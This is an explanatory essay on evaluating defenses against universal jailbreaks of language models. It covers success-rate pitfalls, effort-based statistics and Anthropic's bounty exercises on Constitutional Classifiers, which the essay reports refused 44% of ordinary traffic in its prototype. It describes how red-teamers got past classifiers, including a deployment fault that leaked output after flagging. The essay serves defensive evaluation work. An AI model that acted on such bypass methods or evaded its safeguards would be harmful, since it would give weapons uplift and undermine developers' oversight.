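# Measuring Defenses Against Universal Jailbreaks by Attacker Effort

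## Universal jailbreaks and the limits of success rates on fixed prompts

A jailbreak is a way of getting an AI model to give help that its developer meant it to refuse. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help a person break into a computer network or build a weapon. Developers therefore add safeguards to stop models from giving harmful help. They train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor use, and ban accounts. Some also run classifiers, which are separate models that screen what users type and what the main model writes, and block anything they classify as harmful. To test these safeguards, developers and governments use red teams, people who look for ways past the safeguards and report what they find.

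Safeguards are improving, which the talk *State of Jailbreaks* attributes to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has examined, across a range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, the expert time this took rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, suspects that no developer can currently offer perfect resistance.

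If every safeguard eventually breaks, testers learn little from a pass or fail result and need a measure of degree. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the model gives harmful help. The alternative is attacker effort, which is the working time, skill, queries, computation or money that someone uses to reach a defined break.

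### Why a reusable method matters

A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that gets past the safeguards for most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons, whereas a narrow jailbreak works for only one request or a small class of requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) add in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a universal jailbreak must work reliably and draw out detailed, specific information, so that the attacker effectively has a model with no safeguards.

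How much the difference matters depends on the harm. A model can produce a threatening letter in one answer, and the letter can do its damage as soon as someone sends it. Making a chemical or biological weapon is a long technical process, and a person without training would have new questions for days or weeks. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model gives such a person significant uplift, meaning a real increase in the harm they can do, only under three conditions. The answers must be reliable, because a non-expert cannot check them, and must go well beyond general knowledge. The model must also help with the vast majority of the separate questions that come up.

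Narrow jailbreaks fit those conditions badly. Suppose a project raises 60 questions, and each one needs a new bypass that takes three hours of trial and error to find. Answering them all takes 180 hours, and every search gives the provider another chance to notice the account and close it. A universal jailbreak might take 40 hours to find, but each question after that would take very little time. The argument is weaker for a trained chemist who lacks a single piece of information, since one narrow jailbreak might supply it. Anthropic nevertheless uses this distinction when describing the safeguards on its model Fable 5. It concedes that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, reports that no tester has yet found a universal one for Fable 5, and thinks it likely that someone eventually will.

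### How testers compute a success rate

The tester starts with a fixed list of harmful requests, often 50 or 100 from a public collection, and applies an attack to each. A grader, usually another language model, reads the responses and marks each as a success or failure. The attack success rate is the fraction of requests on the list with at least one success.

The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The figure is usually the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked, so a tester can raise it by allowing more attacks per goal. The list of requests can also be poorly chosen. They examined 160 requests labelled harmful in an earlier comparison of attacks, and one of these asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under political activities,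 they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. Models had been counted as failing on 31% to 52% of the 160 requests with no attack at all.

Even a good list of prompts becomes less useful once it is public, because a developer can train the model to refuse what is on it, which improves the score whether or not the model has become harder to break. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how widespread this problem is by attacking 12 published defenses with methods chosen and tuned for each. Most of the defenses had near-zero attack success rates in their creators' own tests, but the new attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12. Two of the defenses were meant to stop prompt injection, a related attack in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads. Success rates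 against these two were as low as 1% with a standard set of attacks and above 95% with adapted attacks.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They do not regard a defense as secure if a cluster of processors can overcome it in a day. That is the usual standard in computer security, but if no current safeguard can meet it, it does not distinguish a safeguard that lasts ten minutes from one that lasts a month.

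### Retries

Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts. In a test with one attempt per request, it scores about 1%, and the safeguard looks strong. But a determined person will keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 attempts fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%. In general, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that each attempt succeeds.

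Published comparisons have gone wrong on this point. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which one attack scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one. They then sent the 160 requests unaltered to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times each at a high temperature (the setting for how much chance enters the model's choice of words). At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in the earlier comparison had scored 88%, with a somewhat different grader.

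The formula is only a rough guide to real attacks, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from refusals and change their approach, which can make the next attempt more likely to succeed. Providers also react, and can end the series with a ban. At a temperature of zero, a model gives much the same response every time, so repeating a prompt 300 times is little better than trying it once. Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose 100 requests have an average success chance of 1% per attempt. If each has a 1% chance, about 95 of them will succeed within 300 attempts each. If ten have a 10% chance and the other 90 have none, only those ten can ever succeed. For an attacker who does not know how hard their request is, each refusal is evidence that it is one of the hard ones.

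Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, build this variation into a forecast. They assume that each request has its own chance of success and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. When the number of attempts, N, is large, the share of requests still unbroken then shrinks in proportion to N^−α. With α at 0.4, a value they use in a simulation, making ten times as many attempts reduces that share to about 40% of its earlier value.

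From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed rate into the simple retry formula gave an error of 12.04 points, partly because the formula predicts that a request with no successes in the first 100 attempts will never succeed. In their data, one of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini had the lower success rate at one attempt but the higher rate by 15 attempts.

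### The attack's settings

Most attacks can be run with different settings, and researchers tend to publish the success rate for the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) propose two additional measures in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. The variant sensitivity measure is the best success rate minus the mean over all settings tried, divided by the best. It is 0 when every setting works equally well and close to 1 when the best setting works far better than most others. Union coverage is the share of requests for which at least one setting succeeds.

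They tried two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on small open models with 100 requests from HarmBench, a public test set.

| Attack and model | Settings tried | Best rate | Mean rate | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
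| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

In the bijection result for Qwen3-0.6B, no single setting broke much more than half of the requests, but 85% were broken by at least one setting. An attacker willing to make more attempts could therefore switch settings from question to question instead of relying on a universal jailbreak.

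Variant sensitivity depends on which settings the researchers included, since a few ineffective ones lower the mean and raise the sensitivity. With union coverage over 36 settings, the attacker gets 36 tries at each request. Maple and colleagues did not give the best setting 36 tries, so part of the gain may come from repetition. Because of the expense, they did not test any leading commercial models.

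### The grader

If a grader catches a share t of the real successes and wrongly passes a share f of the failures, a true success rate a will appear as t·a + f·(1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the grader passes more failures than it misses successes, so the measured rate averages 60%. On the second, it misses more successes than it passes failures, and the measured rate averages 46%.

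In practice the gaps can be far wider. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with the same 50 requests and graded the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier gives each response a risk score. A larger Qwen3 model grades each response against a written rubric that covers whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

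Keyword matching counted one family of attacks as successful in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), the classifier in 94 (62.7%) and the rubric in 4 (2.7%). The family ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the rubric. When the researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna, they found that 31 only restated the request. For another attack, the rubric counted 56 successes and the classifier none, so the classifier was not consistently the more lenient of the two model graders.

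They also put the 50 requests to Llama 2 with no attack, 100 times each. With one response per request, all three graders had recorded zero successes. With 100, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric, while an informal reading by hand put it near 42%. Repeated sampling alone therefore produced harmful answers that a single response per request had missed, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the grader. Grading errors also accumulate over retries. A grader that wrongly marks 1% of failures as successes, independently each time, will record a success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 tries at each, even if the model never helps.

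These are small and mostly old models. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the whole experiment or validate the rubric grader against human labels, and they claim no statistical significance. But Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found instability of a similar size with other graders. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. Under this rule, raising the grader's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered one attack's success rate from 86% to 32%. Their test set was so small that one changed verdict could move a result by ten percentage points.

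### Cost, and what success rates are good for

Nguyen and colleagues report the success rates of all eight attacks in their study side by side, as shares of 50 requests, but the attacks took different amounts of effort. One drew a single response per request, another could draw up to 25, and a third ran 250 rounds of search with 512 candidates in each. When the researchers changed the allowances for two of the attacks on Vicuna so that both had at most five candidate responses, one attack's success rate fell from 64% to 16% and the other's rose from 32% to 66%. The change also cut the number of separate searches for one of them, so the response limit does not explain the whole swing. Other researchers have since compared attacks at matched budgets, but a success rate alone doesn't show a defender how much effort a jailbreak took.

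Success rates are still useful where effort is hard to measure well. Human red-teaming is expensive, and its results vary with the people who do it. A fixed list of prompts costs little to run, and a developer can rerun it after every change to the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues tested a set of jailbreaks held out of training, and the model refused 14% of them without classifiers and over 95% with classifiers. Such a comparison is fair if the list, the attack allowance and the grader stay the same. Rankings can also be more stable than the success rates they are based on. In experiments by Monteuuis and colleagues, the attacks ranked in the same order with ten verdicts as with one.

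Measuring attacker effort still requires success rates, because the tester has to decide when an attack has succeeded. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which includes estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, counts a method as universal when its success rate exceeds 75% in at least one domain of misuse. Sharma and colleagues gave their red team ten harmful questions and required answers to all ten, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. An effort figure in hours or dollars therefore depends on the list of requests, the grader and the cut-off. If the grader accepts empty answers, the measured effort will be too low.

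## How effort becomes a measurement: the success criterion, the clock and the statistics

Safe manufacturers have a problem much like that of AI developers. A burglar with good tools and enough time can get into almost any safe, so a useful rating has to state how long the safe holds out and against what. UL (2009), an American product-testing organisation, divides burglary-resistant safes into classes such as TL-15, for resistance to tools, and TRTL-30, for resistance to torches and tools. According to *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, from the vendor American Security Safes, a TL-15 door must hold out for 15 minutes against two skilled testers, and the clock runs only while their tools are at work. The testers succeed if they open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches.

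European testers use a more elaborate score, which Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) sets out in adopting the European standard of 2012. They calculate a resistance value V as

V = c × T + B

where T is the total working time in minutes. The coefficient c is higher for tools whose noise, smoke or fumes make it more likely that someone will notice the burglary, and the testers use the highest coefficient of any tool in the attack. B adds points for each tool, to reflect how hard it is to obtain, transport and use. Suppose that testers get through in eight minutes with a tool that has a coefficient of 10 and adds 20 points. The resistance value is then 100.

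Whether that 100 is high enough depends on whether the testers gained partial or complete access. Partial access requires a hole that a test block about 125 mm across can fit through. Complete access requires a hole for a block about 350 mm across, or an open door. A grade III safe needs at least 80 points for partial access and 120 for complete access, so 100 would meet only the first requirement.

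The testers also have advantages that most burglars lack. They study the manufacturer's drawings, may experiment beforehand, and choose the attack they expect to give the lowest score. Standards Malaysia warns that real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer and that results depend on the team's skill.

The effort required can also differ greatly between types of attack on the same object. The 2002 edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations, under *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, required cabinets for the most tightly controlled drugs to resist forced entry for 10 man-minutes and manipulation of the lock for 20 man-hours, which is 120 times as long. A man-hour is one person working for one hour, so two people working for 15 minutes spend 30 man-minutes, whereas a clock that times the tools can show 15 minutes.

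### Effort in place of time

Engineers often describe a machine's reliability by how long it runs between failures. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) wanted a similar measure for security, but saw that time would rarely work for deliberate attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, however weak it is. They proposed replacing time with the attacker's effort, which could include money, hours, experience, ability and what the attacker learns beforehand on a different system. Some attacks take effort but no time, such as a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size.

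To estimate the chance of a breach in the coming year, the owner needs to know how much effort a breach takes and how much effort attackers will spend that year. A red-team exercise helps estimate the effort a breach takes, but it provides almost no information about how much effort attackers will spend.

Effort is harder to record than time. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* lists education, skill, experience, computer time, time online and working hours among effort's likely components, and these have no common unit. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) ran two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and the attacker's reward.

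*Security intrusion process (1997)* describes a later intrusion experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while researchers continuously recorded what they did. Based on this and similar experiments, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) suggested that attackers go through three phases. Breaches are unlikely in the first, the learning phase, much more likely in the standard phase that follows, and unlikely again in the final, innovative phase. During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as one would expect if the chance of a breach in the next hour stayed the same however long the attacker had already worked.

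That finding gives some support to borrowing methods from reliability engineering, but it covers only the intervals between breaches in the middle phase. A test that stops at the first universal jailbreak also includes the learning phase, when the chance of success is lower.

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, preferred to measure security in money. He defined the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. A buyer can set an upper limit on this cost by offering a reward and receiving a working attack, since a criminal could have bought the same attack at that price. The system's developer can set a lower limit by offering a reward for every new vulnerability and repairing each one until the reports stop. Schechter argued that the developer could then claim that breaking the system costs at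 least as much as the reward.

The upper limit is better supported, because someone has sold an attack. The lower limit assumes that capable people heard of the offer, believed that they would be paid and had no better use for their time. It also applies only to the repaired system, not to the earlier version that the testers broke.

Schechter's measure is the lowest cost to any attacker, which differs from the average time a group of testers needs. If nine people would each need $50,000 worth of work to break a system and a tenth person would need $2,000 worth, the cost to break is $2,000. He also noted that a system costing $1,000 to break could protect $100 from a thief, provided the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. An attacker with a universal jailbreak spreads its cost in this way, over every question they later ask.

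### What a test has to fix

Expert effort first entered AI policy as a pass-or-fail test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models had become. For a model at its third safety level, Anthropic required world-class experts to work with prompt engineers and attack the deployed system thoroughly. The system passed if they failed to get information that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. Under Version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite in effect since February 2026, Anthropic assesses the danger from its models in Risk Reports and sets out its plans for reducing that danger in Frontier Safety Roadmaps.

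The word "thoroughly" in the 2023 wording leaves unclear how much effort the experts must make. Even a record of their hours means little unless the tester also specifies the target, the attacker, the access, how the hours are counted and the success criterion.

The target is one version of the model together with one version of its safeguards. If the developer repairs a weakness halfway through, the hours before and after the repair were spent attacking different systems. The attacker is a person or team with a stated level of skill, and their knowledge at the start matters as much as their work during the test. Access covers how many accounts they have, whether the provider bans them for suspicious requests, and whether they can tell which safeguard blocked them. A tester who can continue after every block may finish in a few hours, where an outsider would spend days replacing banned accounts.

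Attack time is hard to measure because it depends on which activities count. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours practising on other models, six hours attacking the target, and four hours checking that the method works on the whole list of questions, while a program runs unattended for 50 hours. The researcher could truthfully report 6, 10 or 40 working hours, or 50 hours of computer time. Someone else using the finished method might take ten minutes. Testers of safes have rules about which time to count. For example, they exclude time spent clearing debris but include time spent freeing a stuck tool.

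Their tool coefficient would also be worth copying. A jailbreak that takes five hours of unremarkable conversation is easier to carry out in practice than one that takes five hours and triggers an alert every few minutes. Counting only hours scores the two equally, unless the provider's bans slow the attacker down during the test.

Three organisations that report effort use different success criteria. The table includes the two already described, from Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and from the *AI Security Leaderboard* by the research organisation FAR.AI, and adds the UK AI Security Institute's.

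| Organisation | When a method counts as universal | Result if it gets full answers to eight of ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Sharma and colleagues) | It gets answers to all ten target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give | No break |
| FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*) | It succeeds on over 75% of requests in at least one domain | Break |
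| UK AI Security Institute | It gets a high rate of compliance with harmful requests | Depends on what counts as high |

Requiring answers to all ten questions is a much stricter criterion than requiring at least eight. If a method has a 90% chance of fully answering each question, and the questions are independent, it has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of answering all ten and about a 93% chance of answering at least eight. Real questions are not independent, because a method that fails on one may fail on others like it. Even so, an attacker who has eight answers could still need many more hours to get the last two.

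A strict criterion sensibly excludes weak jailbreaks, but the extra hours needed to meet it make the safeguard look stronger, even though a misuser might be content with eight answers out of ten. Testers could avoid choosing between a strict and a lenient criterion by recording when the attacker reached each level of success, as the standard for safes does with partial and complete access.

### Whether a break must give useful answers

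Even full compliance does not guarantee good answers. An attack can confuse the model, or burden it with so many extra instructions that it makes mistakes it would not otherwise make. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and measured it. If B is the accuracy of the original model and J is its accuracy after a jailbreak, on the questions that it does not refuse, then

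jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B.

A tax of zero means that the attacker gets everything the model is capable of.

Nikolić and colleagues used harmless questions with known answers so that they could check whether the models' answers were right. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1, a family of open models, to refuse questions on mathematics or biology, and then applied eight kinds of jailbreak. The largest loss was 92% of the original accuracy. The largest models had originally answered over 90% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, and a loss of that size would leave fewer than one answer in ten correct. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, and an attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy was lost. The researchers also reworded mathematics problems to sound dangerous and put them to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two of the attacks got past its refusals in over 99% of cases,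 but jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26%.

In 2025 a developer could have taken some comfort from this, especially since the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that among newer models, the more capable ones lost less. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to Claude models of increasing capability and tested each on five sets of science questions, mainly in biology. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Since the same jailbreaks did less damage to stronger models, better attacks alone cannot explain the change from 2025.

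The strongest automated attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. On the three models that Anthropic protects with its classifiers, it got 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifier and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues found that versions of this attack that evaded the classifier more successfully did no more damage to the answers. They recommend that developers stop relying on a loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe to release.

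This may not hold for every kind of misuse. The questions were multiple-choice, and performance fell more on those that needed reasoning. Averaged over all models, the loss was 21.8% on the test that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that demanded the least. Making a weapon is more like a task with many steps than a multiple-choice test, and in a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 that lacked refusal training, a subset of the jailbreaks lowered performance on such a task by 40% on average.

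Testers still need to check the quality of the answers, but should expect the check to rule out fewer jailbreaks as models improve. If the clock stops as soon as the model complies, it may stop far too early for a weak model and a clumsy attack, because the answers may not yet be good enough to count as success. That gap can almost disappear when the model is strong and the attack is good.

### Time to the first break

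Give the same safeguard to two equally good attackers and one may break it in 20 hours, the other in 200. The effort to the first break is therefore a random variable, E, and a single observed time is only one draw from its distribution. Littlewood and colleagues describe the distribution with a function

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system is still unbroken after effort e. Plotted against effort, this is a survival curve. It starts at 1 and falls as the attackers work. It need not fall to zero, since there may be some chance that no amount of effort will succeed, although the UK AI Security Institute's record of breaking every system it has examined gives little reason to count on that.

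The break rate, or hazard rate, is the chance of a break per additional hour for an attacker who has not yet succeeded. It equals f(e)/R(e), where f(e) is the probability density of the time to the first break and R(e) is the probability of no break in the first e hours. A rate of 0.01 per hour means roughly a 1% chance of success in the next hour.

Most tests end before everyone has succeeded. Suppose four people test a safeguard separately. Two break it, after 40 and 90 hours, and the other two stop after 100 and 170 hours without breaking it. The last two results are censored, meaning they give only a lower bound on the effort needed. Averaging the two successes gives 65 hours, which is much too low because it ignores the people who found the task harder. Treating the two stopping times as if they were breaks gives an average of 100 hours, which is still too low.

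If the break rate is constant, the standard estimate is the number of breaks divided by all the hours worked, including those of attackers who never succeeded. Here that is 2/400, or one break per 200 hours. A survival curve also accounts for the censored results, but doesn't assume a constant rate. One of the four attackers succeeded at 40 hours, which lowers the curve to 75%. One of the three still working at 90 hours succeeded then, which lowers it to 50%. It stays there until 170 hours, after which there is no data.

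Often nobody succeeds at all. With a constant break rate λ, the survival curve is R(e) = e^(−λe), where the first e on the right is the mathematical constant 2.718. If the testers are independent and equally able, only their total number of hours, H, matters, and the chance that the whole test ends without a break is

P(no break) = exp(−λH).

The next step is to find the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting exp(−λH) = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives λH = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so

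λ < 3/H with 95% confidence.

A 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one test in 20 would end without a break.

For a hypothetical test of 1,000 hours with no break, the limit is 0.003 breaks per hour, or an average of at least 333 hours per break. Reporting that the safeguard "withstands 1,000 hours" would be a mistake, because at a rate of 0.003, an attacker who works for 50 hours has a 14% chance of success, and a second 1,000-hour test has a 95% chance of producing a break. To claim with the same confidence that a break takes at least 1,000 hours on average, a developer would need 3,000 hours without one.

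### Where the constant rate fails

The bound is easy to calculate, but its assumptions are strong, and Littlewood and colleagues called the underlying model very naive. Attackers normally start with the ideas they think are most likely to work. As those fail, they move on to worse ideas and the break rate falls.

Learning works in the opposite direction. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, an attacker tries passwords from a finite list without repeating any. With 100 possible passwords, the first guess has a 1% chance of success, but after 50 failures the next has a 2% chance, and after 99 failures the attacker knows the answer. An attacker who learns which requests trigger a classifier makes similar progress, even while every attempt fails. Littlewood's group thought the two tendencies might roughly cancel out, leaving a nearly constant rate, but regarded this as a question for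 experiments.

Shared ideas make the total number of hours misleading. If 50 testers have all read about the same ten techniques and spend their first five hours on them, they have put 250 hours into a search that one person could have finished in five. The formula counts each of those hours as new evidence. Testers who talk to one another waste less time, but their results are no longer independent.

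Testers also give up, and their reasons can bias the estimated break rate. Statistical methods for censored results assume that those who stop would have had the same chance of success in the next hour as those who continue. That is reasonable if everyone stops because the test is over. If people leave when they run out of ideas, the estimate will be too high, because they would have been less likely than average to succeed in the next hour. It will be too low if the best testers leave early for better-paid work.

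Uneven skill among testers is perhaps the most serious problem for a safety claim. Suppose ten people each spend 100 hours on a safeguard. Nine have no chance of breaking it, and the tenth is an expert with a break rate of 0.02 per hour, who would need 50 hours on average. The chance that the expert fails in 100 hours is exp(−2), or about 14%. When that happens, the developer will see 1,000 hours without a break and calculate an average of at least 333 hours per break. That is correct for the ten testers together, whose average rate is 0.002 per hour, but badly wrong for the expert, who is the attacker the developer should worry about.

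These problems explain why 1,000 people working for three hours each are a different test from three people working for 1,000 hours each. Both come to 3,000 hours, and if nobody succeeds, the formula gives the same limit of 0.001 breaks per hour. But suppose an attacker needs 20 hours to understand the safeguard before having any chance of success. None of the 1,000 people gets that far, so their 3,000 hours provide no evidence about what a persistent attacker could do. The group of three spends 2,940 of its 3,000 hours past that point.

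Suppose instead that the weakness takes an hour to exploit, but only one person in 100 would think of it. Among 1,000 people, about ten will, so the test will almost certainly find the weakness. Among three people, the chance that anyone thinks of it is about 3%. If no one does, their remaining hours may add little, because they will be searching in the wrong places.

A test with many people working briefly is therefore better at finding weaknesses that need an unusual idea, while one with a few people working for a long time is better at finding those that need persistence. If a developer publishes only the total hours, readers can't tell which kind of test it ran. They need at least the number of people, the hours each person worked, and when each succeeded or stopped.

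## Paid red-team exercises counted in hours

In a series of exercises, Anthropic offered outsiders money for finding universal jailbreaks and published estimates of the hours they worked. The participants attacked successive versions of Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2025. To build it, Anthropic writes a constitution, a list of the kinds of content the model may and may not produce. A language model uses the list to generate many harmful and harmless example conversations, and Anthropic trains classifiers to tell them apart. In the early versions, one classifier screened the user's input, and another screened the answer as the model wrote it and could stop a harmful answer partway through.

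### The prototype

The first exercise lasted two months and tested a prototype meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic recruited most of the red-teamers through a public announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, which drew about 800 applications. Anthropic used Claude 3 Opus, one of its earlier models, to score the applicants for effort, skill and ethics. It invited 405 people, most of whom had tried to jailbreak models before. An estimated 183 of them became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

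The red-teamers tried to get answers to ten questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions their method worked on. Sharma and colleagues graded the answers against a checklist of key information drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's answers did on average. Red-teamers knew the system's design. For most of the exercise, they could also resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed, which is more feedback than a real attacker would get.

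Red-teamers submitted 113 reports, and 85 remained after the organisers removed those that were irrelevant, off-topic or replaced by a resubmission. None passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no red-teamer passed on more than six across all their reports. The questions varied widely in difficulty, with only four reports passing on the hardest and more than 30 on the easiest. The researchers thought many of the best reports exploited the grading checklist rather than the safeguards, with answers that earned points but gave little usable help.

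One report came closer than any of these and at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The organisers then found a deployment fault that let participants keep receiving an answer for up to 128 tokens (small pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this report because the classifier had worked correctly. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but the exercise had one break if judged as a test of the whole system, since an attacker would not care which part failed.

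The prototype was also far too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Its classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, and Anthropic acknowledged that they took a lot of computing power to run. The same paper reports much better figures for a later system with smaller classifiers, which added 23.7% to computation and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The 183 red-teamers never attacked that system, so the thousands of hours of red-teaming and the low overhead were measured on different safeguards.

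### How Anthropic estimated the hours

Sharma and colleagues estimated how long red-teamers worked from usage logs. They divided the logs into equal intervals and counted an interval as working time if the person sent at least one query in it. With ten-minute intervals, for example, someone who sent queries at 9:02, 9:08 and 9:31 would have worked for 20 minutes. To choose the interval length, they asked participants to report their hours, paying $50 per response regardless of the answer, and looked for the length that best matched the reports of 69 people.

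This gave an average estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary therefore reflects the cautious end of the range. But if participants exaggerated their hours, as Sharma and colleagues admit they may have, the whole range is too high, and even 3,000 hours may be an overestimate.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by Constitutional Classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader told participants whether they had passed. Two days after the start, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

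Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's method borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and substantially change the method for some of the others. The other two participants' methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, $25,000 more than it had advertised.

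According to Anthropic, the 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. All 13,960 participants together spent more than 10,000 hours. Anthropic used the smaller group to see how the system performed against people with some jailbreaking ability, which is sensible but excludes many hours of failed work. The demonstration therefore had one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours if only the smaller group's time counts, or one per 10,000 or more hours if everyone's does. If passing all eight levels by any method counts as a success, the smaller group had one success per 925 hours.

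The grader also made the results slightly uncertain. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, and it regraded the two participants who had reached the last level without passing it.

The attackers had an easier task than in real life in two ways. They learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real misuser might find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses.

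### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. The "last-generation" system has separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, like the prototype, but with settings lenient enough for everyday use. The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, which makes disguised content easier to recognise. In the two-stage system, a small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The production-grade system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which adds almost no computation because it is a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces while it writes.

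Red-teamers tried to get each system to answer eight questions and could earn up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign. Cunningham and colleagues kept the prototype's standard for a passing answer. They counted a method as universal if it produced passing answers to all eight questions, and as a high-risk vulnerability if it did so for more than five.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme | Computing cost relative to last generation | Refusals in real use |
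|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The published total of 1,700 hours (1,736 by the researchers' estimate) is for the production-grade system. The person who found its only high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that using the system on all Claude Opus 4 traffic would add roughly 1% to computation.

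Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks for the first-generation system, and reported needing an average of 27 hours. That system has the same basic design as the prototype, so the prototype may have held out partly because it refused almost half of everything. Anthropic mentions only one universal jailbreak in a bounty programme for the first generation, while Cunningham and colleagues count four, probably because the two figures refer to different exercises.

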